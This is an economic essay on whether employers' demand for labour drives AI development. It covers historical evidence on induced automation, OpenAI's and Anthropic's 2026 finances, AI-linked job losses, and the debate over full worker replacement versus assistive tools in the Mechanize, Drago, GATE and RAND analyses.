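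The second loss came from a change of policy. From 1942 the Bracero programme let Mexican labourers work seasonally on American farms, and by 1964 they made up about 11 per cent of seasonal farm workers. The United States ended the programme that December, hoping to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel, in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found that this had no detectable effect on farm wages or employment. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, who cite this work, farms instead adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. This too is adoption, and it suggests that machines can arrive quickly enough to prevent a wage rise. If so, researchers who looked only for rising wages would miss the connection between scarce labour and mechanisation.

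San asked whether the end of the programme also led to new inventions. Foreign workers had done 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 per cent on tobacco, so lettuce growers had far more reason to want new machinery. San searched the text of American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 and matched 2,563 of them to 16 crops. After 1964, patents for the crops that had relied most on foreign workers rose sharply compared with the others, and they stayed high for more than 15 years. The effect was stronger for tasks that needed the most labour.

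The new machines did not fully make up for the lost workers. In the participating states, farmland lost more value in the counties that had depended most on the programme.

### Does the same hold for AI?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from factories and farms. Of the firms studied, the small information firms in Nain and Wang's research are the most like today's AI companies, and they did respond to higher wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between ageing and software patents, but this is weak evidence about AI, because a shortage of assembly-line workers gives nobody a reason to buy software that does office work.

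The effect of graduates' pay is a bigger problem. Hémous and colleagues found that higher pay for graduates discouraged automation, and AI systems increasingly do graduates' work. The likely reason for their result is that factory robots need skilled people to program and maintain them, so the robots become more expensive to run when those people's pay rises. An AI system can replace skilled workers, depend on them or do both. Suppose a specialist earns $100 an hour and must spend 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of an AI system's work. Leaving aside the cost of the AI itself, the effect of a 10 per cent rise in specialists' pay on the saving from using the system depends on whose work it takes over.

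| Work the AI takes over | Saving per hour at first | Saving after specialists get a 10 per cent rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specialist's own ($100 an hour) | $75 | $82.50 |
| A clerk's ($30 an hour) | $5 | $2.50 |

The same pay rise makes the first system more attractive but halves the value of the second. The negative effect in the machinery data may therefore reverse for AI that replaces experts, provided it doesn't need too many other experts to supervise it.

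This is still a prediction. Hémous and colleagues ask in their conclusion how far rising pay for skilled workers explains the development of AI, and leave the question to future research. The University of Zurich also called for this research when the paper came out in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for AI since then. Economists who study AI patents have tended to study the reverse question of how AI affects pay and profits. Patents may also be a poor measure of progress in AI, because companies keep many of their methods secret.

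All these studies also measure improvements to technology that people already understood. Hémous and colleagues took many of their search terms from surveys of American factories in 1988 and 1993, so most of what they counted as automation was established by the time their patent data began. They suggest that firms reacted within two years because they prioritised existing projects. High wages led companies to build more and better robots once engineers knew how to build them. The studies don't test whether high wages would also have led companies to fund decades of research with no product in sight, and much of the early work behind modern AI came from universities. The evidence is therefore much stronger that demand can sustain AI development than that it could have started it.

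The wage changes in these studies were also small. After Hémous and colleagues controlled for differences between firms and trends within industries, customers' low-skill wages typically varied by about three per cent. AI developers hope to save their customers most of a worker's wage, and an elasticity estimated from small changes is an unreliable guide to how much invention the prospect of such a large saving would produce.

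San raises the possibility that AI could reduce demand for further AI by putting people out of work, which would make labour plentiful and cheap again. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for this, but also for the opposite. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which lowers their wages, but it also makes production cheaper, which increases demand for the work that people still do. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, the first effect is stronger and wages fall. When the saving is large, wages can rise, which gives inventors a reason to automate more.

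## Is demand for labour what pays for AI today?

High wages lead companies to improve machines that engineers already know how to build, and AI is now one of those machines. If demand for robot labour sustains AI development, the money for it should come from customers who want work done or from investors who expect such customers later.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are the two largest businesses that sell little besides AI. By autumn 2026 their combined revenue was about $130 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of the $62 trillion the world pays for labour.

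### Do customers cover the costs?

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's was about $17 billion. Both companies made a loss that quarter. 孙 (2026) reports OpenAI's in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, a Chinese report on a call between the company and its investors, and Rijo (2026) reports Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

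Both companies also publish annualised revenue, their latest rate of sales scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's figure is in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) and Anthropic's in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
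| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of September) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

The two columns are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its cloud sales.

Customers covered 48 per cent of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter, up from 40 per cent in the second, and investors paid for the rest.

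Anthropic comes much closer to funding itself from what its customers pay. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash and it spent only $0.5 billion on equipment, according to an analysis of its share-sale prospectus (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By October it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but the research firm Sacra traces $94 billion of that to a change in the value of notes that convert into shares, which cost the company no cash.

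The bills for data centres will be much larger. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, more than its present annual sales. In the second quarter Anthropic took in about $2 for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need average sales of more than $220 billion a year. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value, so it will owe that money whatever its sales are.

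Sales therefore cover roughly all of Anthropic's current costs and about half of OpenAI's, but not the data centres that either company wants next.

### What are the customers buying?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a full breakdown of its revenue by use, but both have released enough to estimate one. OpenAI earns about half its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. The consumer half includes advertising, which had reached $1 billion a year by the end of August. Anthropic divides its customers by size. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September accounted for 74 per cent of its revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Anthropic has no advertising network and is not building one, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

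Applying those shares to annualised revenue gives the following estimates.

| What customers buy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services for businesses | $25 billion | $60 billion | $85 billion |
| Consumer subscriptions and small accounts | $24 billion | $21 billion | $45 billion |
| Advertising | $1 billion | None | $1 billion |

Businesses thus supply about two-thirds of the money, and probably a little more, since some of Anthropic's small accounts belong to small firms.

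Governments seem to supply little of the money that pays for AI directly. No single customer accounted for more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although government agencies may count as separate customers or buy through a cloud company. Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year were also 14 times those of a year earlier, despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

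Businesses can buy AI to help their workers rather than replace them. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Claude for something other than programming, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, or 1.5 per cent of a $60,000 wage. It's a plausible price for a tool that helps somebody work, but far below what an employer would pay for a machine that did the whole job.

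Programming looks different. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) credits this mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, a programming agent. Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. That was at most about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, but this figure excludes programming that customers do with Claude through other companies' software.

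Sacra also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Few of them can have nine times as many employees. Some will have extended a small trial to the whole company, but growth that large is easier to explain if agents are doing more of the work and customers are paying according to how much work the agents do.

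At OpenAI, business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent, so businesses accounted for about three-quarters of the growth. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, attributed the growth to programming, cybersecurity products and Dots, a line of AI agents for companies, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

A programming agent does work that a programmer would otherwise have done, so it counts as robot labour. It rarely replaces a programmer completely, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check the result. It also writes some code that nobody would have paid a programmer to write.

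Consumer spending is also hard to classify as demand for labour. OpenAI's nearly 100 million paying users spend about $16 a month each, and many of them want company, entertainment or help with homework. But a tenant who asks ChatGPT to explain a lease, and would otherwise have paid a lawyer, is buying robot labour.

If all consumers stopped paying for AI, OpenAI would lose half its revenue and Anthropic at most a quarter. The industry would still take in about $85 billion a year from businesses, far more than it took in from all customers two years ago.

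### How much rests on work that AI can't do yet?

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

By a rough calculation, present sales can explain only about a fifth of that price, and the rest is a bet on growth. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year permanently and 20 per cent of it was profit, a higher share than the company has managed so far. Its profit would be about $16 billion a year. At 20 times yearly profit, a fairly ordinary price for an established company, Anthropic would be worth about $320 billion.

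Companies and investors are fairly open that they expect growth to come from the labour market. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* that in August Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is what a company would earn each year if it made every possible sale. Anthropic's figure, reportedly based on all the work that AI models could do, is about half the world's wage bill. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that for products such as Claude's programming tools, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

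Anthropic's estimate is advertising as much as analysis. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the value of every mile people travelled by car or public transport. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure absurd because the American economy produces only a little more in a year. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the estimate as a mission statement and make their own forecasts from the company's contracts and products over the next five years or so. He also warns that specialised models built on cheap open-source systems could take much of the business, in which case buyers would keep most of the savings on wages.

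But investors don't need to believe the $30 trillion figure. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The upper figure is about 0.7 per cent of the world's wage bill.

It's hard to see where else Anthropic could get $450 billion a year. At $16 a month, it would need more than two billion subscribers. Another company might earn that much from advertising, but Anthropic doesn't sell any. Businesses are unlikely to pay that much for assistance, since at $75 a month per employee it would take 500 million employees. So Anthropic's investors do seem to assume that companies will pay for AI to do a good deal of work that people do now. OpenAI has more alternatives, with 1.2 billion weekly users and a new advertising business.

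Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reaches a similar view of the whole industry. It projected that the computing clusters for training the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, and said this spending could be justified if AI can automate significant tasks across the economy. It also said that a change in investor sentiment could interrupt the trend. Hickey thinks investors have already created a bubble. To the extent he is right, some of the money comes from people who hope to sell their shares at a higher price and needn't care what AI is used for.

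Mowshowitz points to a different expectation in the prospectus, that AI will improve AI. On his reading, this is Anthropic's core plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is also robot labour, since highly paid researchers do this work now, but the developer is its own customer. It saves wages and, more importantly, gets a better product to sell.

### Are people losing work to AI?

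If businesses are buying labour from AI companies, some of them should be buying less of it from people. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers alone lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. A company with falling sales may blame AI because that sounds better than losing customers, and another may not mention AI because replacing people is unpopular. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend, though people laid off from jobs such as copywriting are unlikely to get them.

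Companies can also replace people by not hiring them. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and both organisations name AI as a possible cause.

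The timing suggests that AI wasn't the only cause. The decline began just a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when no AI system could do much office work unaided. Many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates were making them cut costs. AI better explains why hiring hasn't recovered than why it fell. The trend is also a guess about how many office workers the economy would have needed.

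Of the jobs that have disappeared, those in call centres most closely match what AI companies sell. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), found that global employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. If companies had merely moved the work to cheaper countries, jobs there would have made up for the losses. Customers may also be using websites and apps, an older form of automation, for things they once telephoned about. In the Philippines, however, the industry's trade association says that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

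If employers paid AI companies half of a $60,000 wage for each worker they replaced, $85 billion a year in AI spending would mean about 2.8 million workers had been replaced. That's far more than the announced layoffs and nearly twice the number of missing white-collar jobs, not all of which AI can explain. Much of the spending must therefore go on help for existing employees, work that nobody did before, or experiments.

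### Does the same money pay for physical robots?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from software. Robot makers serve an older market, whose customers buy much more purely to save labour. Factories have bought robot arms for that reason for decades, and their orders paid for better arms long before language models existed.

Humanoid robots, which could in principle use the same tools and buildings as people, are a much smaller business. Unitree charges $13,500 for its child-sized model. At that price, manufacturers would have to sell 1.26 million humanoids to match Anthropic's revenue over three months. That is more than three times the number of industrial robots that firms worldwide installed in 2017.

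Not every sale of a humanoid robot shows demand for labour. A university may buy one to study walking, and a shop may put one in its window for publicity. A sale counts as demand for labour only if the buyer would otherwise have paid somebody to do the work. Sales of physical robots, whoever buys them, cover almost none of the cost of developing today's leading AI models.

### Who paid before there was labour to sell?

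For most of its history, AI could not supply labour. From the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency funded much of the AI research at American universities. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's systems, survived long periods when companies showed little interest in them, mainly because academics kept working on them.

Companies came in later, and at first they didn't behave much like sellers of labour. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that publishing it was "not profit-optimal", since it let every competitor use the idea. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a promise of $1 billion from donors who expected no return, though it later said that about $130 million had arrived. ChatGPT's release set off the investment boom, but according to Drago, most people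 at OpenAI had not expected it to succeed. He concludes that choices like these sped AI up well before it made economic sense.

Google's decision is weaker evidence than it seems, because letting researchers publish helps a company hire better ones, and the transformer was first tested on translation, which people do for a living. But advertising paid for the research, and however we interpret the decision, nobody was buying robot labour from Google.

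So demand for labour did not start modern AI, but it is harder to tell whether it could have. Mechanize, whose essay Drago was answering, argues that inventions follow quickly once the necessary conditions exist. It calculates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If Mechanize is right, curiosity and donations may have made little difference to when modern AI arrived, because somebody hoping to save wages would soon have found the same methods.

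Drago replies that societies often fail to develop useful things. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts, although people carried their goods on foot. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that a person can push a wheelbarrow. He also mentions that the Aztecs used slaves to transport goods. Theories of induced innovation predict little effort to save labour that cheap, so the absence of carts is not evidence against them.

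The origin of the computing power is a problem for Mechanize's reply. Nvidia developed its chips for video games, and researchers later found they were good for training neural networks. Even if invention follows automatically once such chips exist, buyers in another market had to pay for them first.

The long wait for a return is also evidence against the idea that employers' demand alone could have driven AI development. The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and ChatGPT appeared 66 years later. An investor who wanted a return of 10 per cent a year would have paid less than $2 billion in 1956 for a guaranteed $1 trillion in 2022. With a one per cent chance of success, the figure falls to about $19 million, and rivals could have copied most of the discoveries the investor funded.

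Private investors did pay in advance once the wait for a return was shorter. By 2019 donations could no longer cover OpenAI's computing costs, so it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than three years before ChatGPT. When Microsoft invested, the transformer was public, and OpenAI had used it to build a program that wrote passable English.

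## Would buyers want full replacements, and ones that keep improving?

Investors are betting that customers will eventually buy machines that do whole jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the three founders of Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that somebody will inevitably build agents that fully replace workers, because such agents are far more useful than tools that only assist them. They think a company can only choose whether to build these agents itself or wait for others to do it.

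They have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mechanize sells its simulated workplaces to the leading AI labs, and its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

### A thousand robots in a thousand rooms

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to improve room cleaning. An inventor could give the cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a humanoid robot that cleans the room alone. With either tool, somebody still has to be in every room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. But a manufacturer can build a thousand robots, which can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning applies to virtually every job.

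They accept that AI will mostly assist people at first because its abilities are limited. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett thought training agents to do any job on a computer could take 10 to 20 years, and the other two thought 20 to 30.

Some numbers make the comparison clearer. Suppose a cleaner earns $30 an hour and takes an hour to clean a room by hand.

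| Method | Human time per room | Wages per room | People needed to clean 1,000 rooms in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 60 minutes | $30 | 1,000 |
| With a better vacuum | 30 minutes | $15 | 500 |
| A robot, with a person checking | 3 minutes | $1.50 | 50 |
| A robot alone | None | $0 | 0 |

The robot that needs checking isn't a full replacement, but it already saves a hotel $28.50 a room in wages. Removing the checker would save only another $1.50. If a fully independent robot cost $2 a room more to run, or broke more lamps, the hotel would keep the checker. So the example shows that buyers want machines that need very little human time, but it doesn't support the founders' stronger claim that buyers want machines that need none.

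The last $1.50 could matter much more if every employer automated at once. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the world economy, helps explain why. It treats tasks as complements, so doing more of one is worth little unless the others increase too. If a hospital could get unlimited paperwork done for free, it still couldn't treat more patients than its nurses could look after. (Mechanize's founders all worked on GATE, and launched the company less than a month after Epoch AI released it.)

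Let *f* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do in unlimited amounts, while people go on doing the rest as before. The economy's total useful labour then grows by a factor of

(1 − *f*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number, and a more negative value means that tasks are worse substitutes for each other. Epoch AI gives an example in which *ρ* is −0.5 and automating a third of tasks multiplies the total by 2.25. By the same formula, automating 90 per cent of tasks multiplies it by 100, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by 10,000.

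No machine can supply unlimited work, so these figures are far too high, but the pattern still supports Barnett and colleagues. The few tasks that people still do hold back everything else, and the people who do them become expensive. If the hotel's checker came to cost $300 an hour, an independent robot would save $15 a room, which would be a good reason to invent one.

In late 2025, AI was much better at helping with work than at doing all of it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. The best models' output came close to the experts' in quality, and the paper also analysed how a model under human oversight might do such tasks faster and more cheaply than an expert alone. At about the same time, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs launched the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on whole freelance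 projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications. The systems succeeded at 2.5 per cent of them.

By July 2026 the success rate had reached 16.1 per cent, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. That is a sixfold rise in nine months, but AI working alone still failed about five times in six. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so human oversight doesn't explain the whole gap between their results. Still, the gap fits the founders' view that AI assists people before it replaces them.

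### Has the choice already been made?

Barnett and colleagues also make a much broader claim about history, that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order, whatever anybody decides.

Their main evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s, and the two engines reportedly first ran within about a month of each other. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones.

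These cases are good evidence that inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. Likewise, a single company that refused to build labour-replacing agents would probably delay them only a little. But a list of simultaneous inventions can't include technologies that nobody invented, so it doesn't show how often people pass up a useful one.

Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, gives other examples of this besides the Aztecs' toy wheels. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the 14th century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Delays this long are hard to reconcile with the founders' claim that invention follows quickly once the conditions are right. These examples are weaker evidence about AI, since several rich companies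 are now trying to build much the same product, and builders forgot how to make Roman concrete rather than deciding against it.

The founders also argue that governments could easily restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within five years. The founders accept that human cloning looks like an exception to this pattern, but they point out that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation.

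Drago objects that the claim first covered technology in general but now covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. He also calls it unfalsifiable, because the founders can say that any technology people gave up lacked a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of how they use history, but we can apply the test of decisive advantage to AI in advance. A machine that saved most of a wage would benefit its buyer within a year or so, unlike cloning.

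The nuclear examples raise harder problems for the founders. States bought the weapons for reasons unrelated to saving wages, so the weapons aren't evidence of what employers' demand could achieve alone. A society that can give up nuclear power because the substitutes are nearly as good might also be able to give up full replacements, if workers with good tools are nearly as good. Whether they are depends on costs like the hotel's $1.50, which we can't learn from the history of nuclear power.

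### Could people with tools keep up?

Drago thinks AI that helps people could compete with AI that replaces them, if someone develops it early enough. He also has a commercial interest, since Workshop Labs is building AI that belongs to an individual user and learns that person's values and knowledge.

Drago's main precedent is renewable energy. Fossil fuels were once much cheaper, but governments and investors supported renewables until they could compete. Solar power became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of it, and he expects tools for workers to improve in a similar way.

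Renewable energy shows that people can steer a technology for decades against the market price. But the comparison is imperfect, because solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, and a buyer who finds solar cheaper can switch. A worker with a tool costs a wage as well as the price of the tool. If an independent machine costs $10,000 a year and a worker with a tool costs $60,000, the worker has to add at least $50,000 a year in value that the machine can't.

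Drago also says that a technology with terrible side effects creates a market for a better one. For renewables, much of that market came from subsidies. Most of the people harmed by climate change didn't choose the power stations, so their losses didn't affect the stations' profits. Renewables are therefore better evidence of what governments can do than of what customers will demand.

Drago also argues that very few people can advance the most capable AI, so they have some power over what companies build. He writes that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and reportedly had to add another $500 million before the researcher accepted. He suspects that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable partly because it needs to recruit such people. If enough of them refused to join, they could cause delays. But an offer of $1.5 billion shows how badly companies want the work done, and theories of induced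 innovation predict that companies will try to automate work that expensive.

Drago expects automation to create demand for tools that keep threatened workers competitive, much as fast food creates demand for weight-loss drugs, and he expects workers to pay for them. There are far more workers than employers, so companies selling to workers would get feedback from more customers and could improve their products faster. He concedes that this market may collapse if too many people lose their incomes first, so he wants companies to start now.

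This market already exists to some extent, since many people pay for their own AI subscriptions. But a tool that makes a clerk faster is only worth buying while employers still want clerks. A personal AI that had learned everything the clerk knows could also do the job while the clerk stayed at home. Drago answers that the clerk would control the AI and collect its earnings. That would still be robot labour, owned by the worker, so this part of his plan would change who profits from automation more than whether it happens.

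Not all of Drago's proposals have this problem. He also wants companies to develop narrow systems that are far better than people at one thing, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These could be valuable without being able to take over anyone's whole job.

### How much more would replacements produce?

Sytsma estimates the difference between assistance and replacement for a whole economy. The RAND study simulated Tool World and Agent World 1,000 times, and each time drew uncertain quantities, such as the computing power that an agent needs, at random from wide ranges. Output in the two worlds is:

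Tool World: *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1−*α*)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1−*α*)

*Y* is output, *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people. Sytsma lets *ω* vary from 1 to 10. The exponent *α*, set at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. Agent World can increase *N* by buying more computers.

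| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A minority of runs with explosive growth greatly raise Agent World's average. At the median growth rates, its economy would be about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's by 2045, compared with three to four times using the averages.

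Tool World is also at a disadvantage because its AI tools directly help only researchers, making them between 10 and 90 per cent more productive. Other workers benefit only when the researchers' discoveries improve technology in general, so Tool World's output doesn't change if a clerk with an AI tool pays twice as many invoices in a day. Agents are always at least as productive as the average worker. The study therefore shows how much faster an economy might grow if its workforce could expand without limit, but it is poor evidence that a firm would get more from a replacement than from a good tool.

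Every run assumes the agents are safe, so Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's greater safety would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth. The answer is between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's current yearly output, and it is lower for societies that dislike risk more. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold, given that some people fear AI could kill everyone. An employer deciding whether to buy an agent would have little reason to make the same calculation, because most of the benefits of safety would go to other people.

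### What happens when AI can do every task?

Even if firms want full replacements, they might stop paying for improvements once they have them. In GATE, that is roughly what happens. The model divides computing power between training, which makes AI more capable, and running AI systems, which gets work done. Training increases the fraction of tasks that AI can do, according to this formula:

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *C*₁ − log *C*₀)

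*C* is the amount of computing behind the AI, adjusted for better algorithms, and *f* is the fraction of tasks AI can do. Until *C* reaches a threshold, *C*₀, *f* stays at its initial value, *f*₀, which is about 10 per cent. When *C* reaches *C*₁, *f* reaches 100 per cent. With the model's standard settings, each tenfold increase in *C* between *C*₀ and *C*₁ automates roughly another 15 per cent of tasks. Beyond *C*₁, more computing automates nothing because no tasks are left, so training stops in the model.

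This result comes from how the model defines progress, and isn't evidence of what buyers would want. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, all of which people can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model is likely to make poor predictions about what happens after full automation, and that training might still be useful for valuable tasks that no human can perform.

Buyers would also have reasons to want better AI for ordinary tasks, including lower prices. Suppose every firm can replace a $60,000-a-year clerk with a machine that costs $10,000 a year. Buyers would then compare any new machine with the old machine instead of the clerk. If a rival machine does the same job for $6,000, a firm saves $4,000 a year by switching. Even a free machine would save only $10,000, a fifth of what the first one saved, so the incentive to cut costs becomes weaker for each job. Lower prices may make up for this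 by increasing sales. If the price elasticity of demand is −2 at every price, halving the price quadruples the amount customers buy and doubles the seller's revenue.

GATE includes some of this, since research on chips and software keeps making computing cheaper. But in GATE, each task needs a fixed minimum of computing, adjusted for algorithms, that further training can't reduce. In practice, developers often train a smaller model to do a larger one's work for less money.

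Reliability may be worth more than a lower price. For example, cutting the yearly risk of a $1 million failure from three per cent to one per cent saves an expected $20,000 a year, twice what the machine costs. GATE doesn't include such differences, because tasks in the model are either automatable or not.

In some work, buyers also need to do better than somebody else. A company in a lawsuit may start with an AI lawyer as good as the best human one, but it will pay for a better one if its opponent has the same model. The opponent then has to upgrade too. Trading and computer security work similarly. In these markets no level of ability is good enough for long, so demand for improvement continues past human ability. Nobody knows how much of the economy this would cover, but it's the most direct way ordinary commercial demand could lead to superintelligence.

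Some work is beyond any human, such as designing a drug that every human team has failed to design. The buyer pays for the drug, and its value isn't limited by any worker's wage. Strictly speaking, this isn't robot labour, because the machine isn't replacing a person. Demand for superhuman discoveries is therefore a separate source of money, even if the same company sells both. Demand for robot labour alone could drive AI far beyond human ability only through price, reliability and competition between buyers.

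GATE also can't show that profit would pay for the earlier stages, because its investment decisions are made by an imaginary planner who maximises households' wellbeing. The basic version also assumes that investors know full automation is possible. With the standard settings, the planner immediately spends 20 per cent of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. The paper, *GATE* (2025), lists the lack of competition between companies among the model's main limitations. A real company can't keep all the benefits of its research and may doubt that every task can be automated, so it would invest less than the planner.

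### Is research a better market than ordinary work?

Many people in the industry expect AI to have its greatest effect by doing research. Erdil and Barnett disagreed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which they wrote before they founded Mechanize. Fortune reported that some people in AI safety saw their move from studying automation to selling it as a betrayal.

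Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that growth, or about 20 per cent of it, to research and development, half of it private and half public. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

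Erdil and Barnett also compare how labour and research affect American output. A one per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of a one per cent increase in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company also usually can't keep most of the benefit of a discovery, because other firms copy it or build on it. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

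On these figures, ordinary work is the larger market, but a dollar spent on research raises output about four times as much as a dollar spent on labour. One per cent more research raises output a fifth as much as one per cent more labour, and costs a twentieth as much. This estimate is rough, since research also needs laboratories and may take years to pay off. Still, if good AI is scarce at first, research could be the best use for it, even though most of the eventual sales are elsewhere.

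Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI can automate research before most other jobs, because research takes more than abstract reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. They argue that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

Erdil and Barnett are also sceptical that AI could improve itself very quickly by automating AI research, because testing new ideas takes computing power. If researchers and computing power are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before AI software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research.

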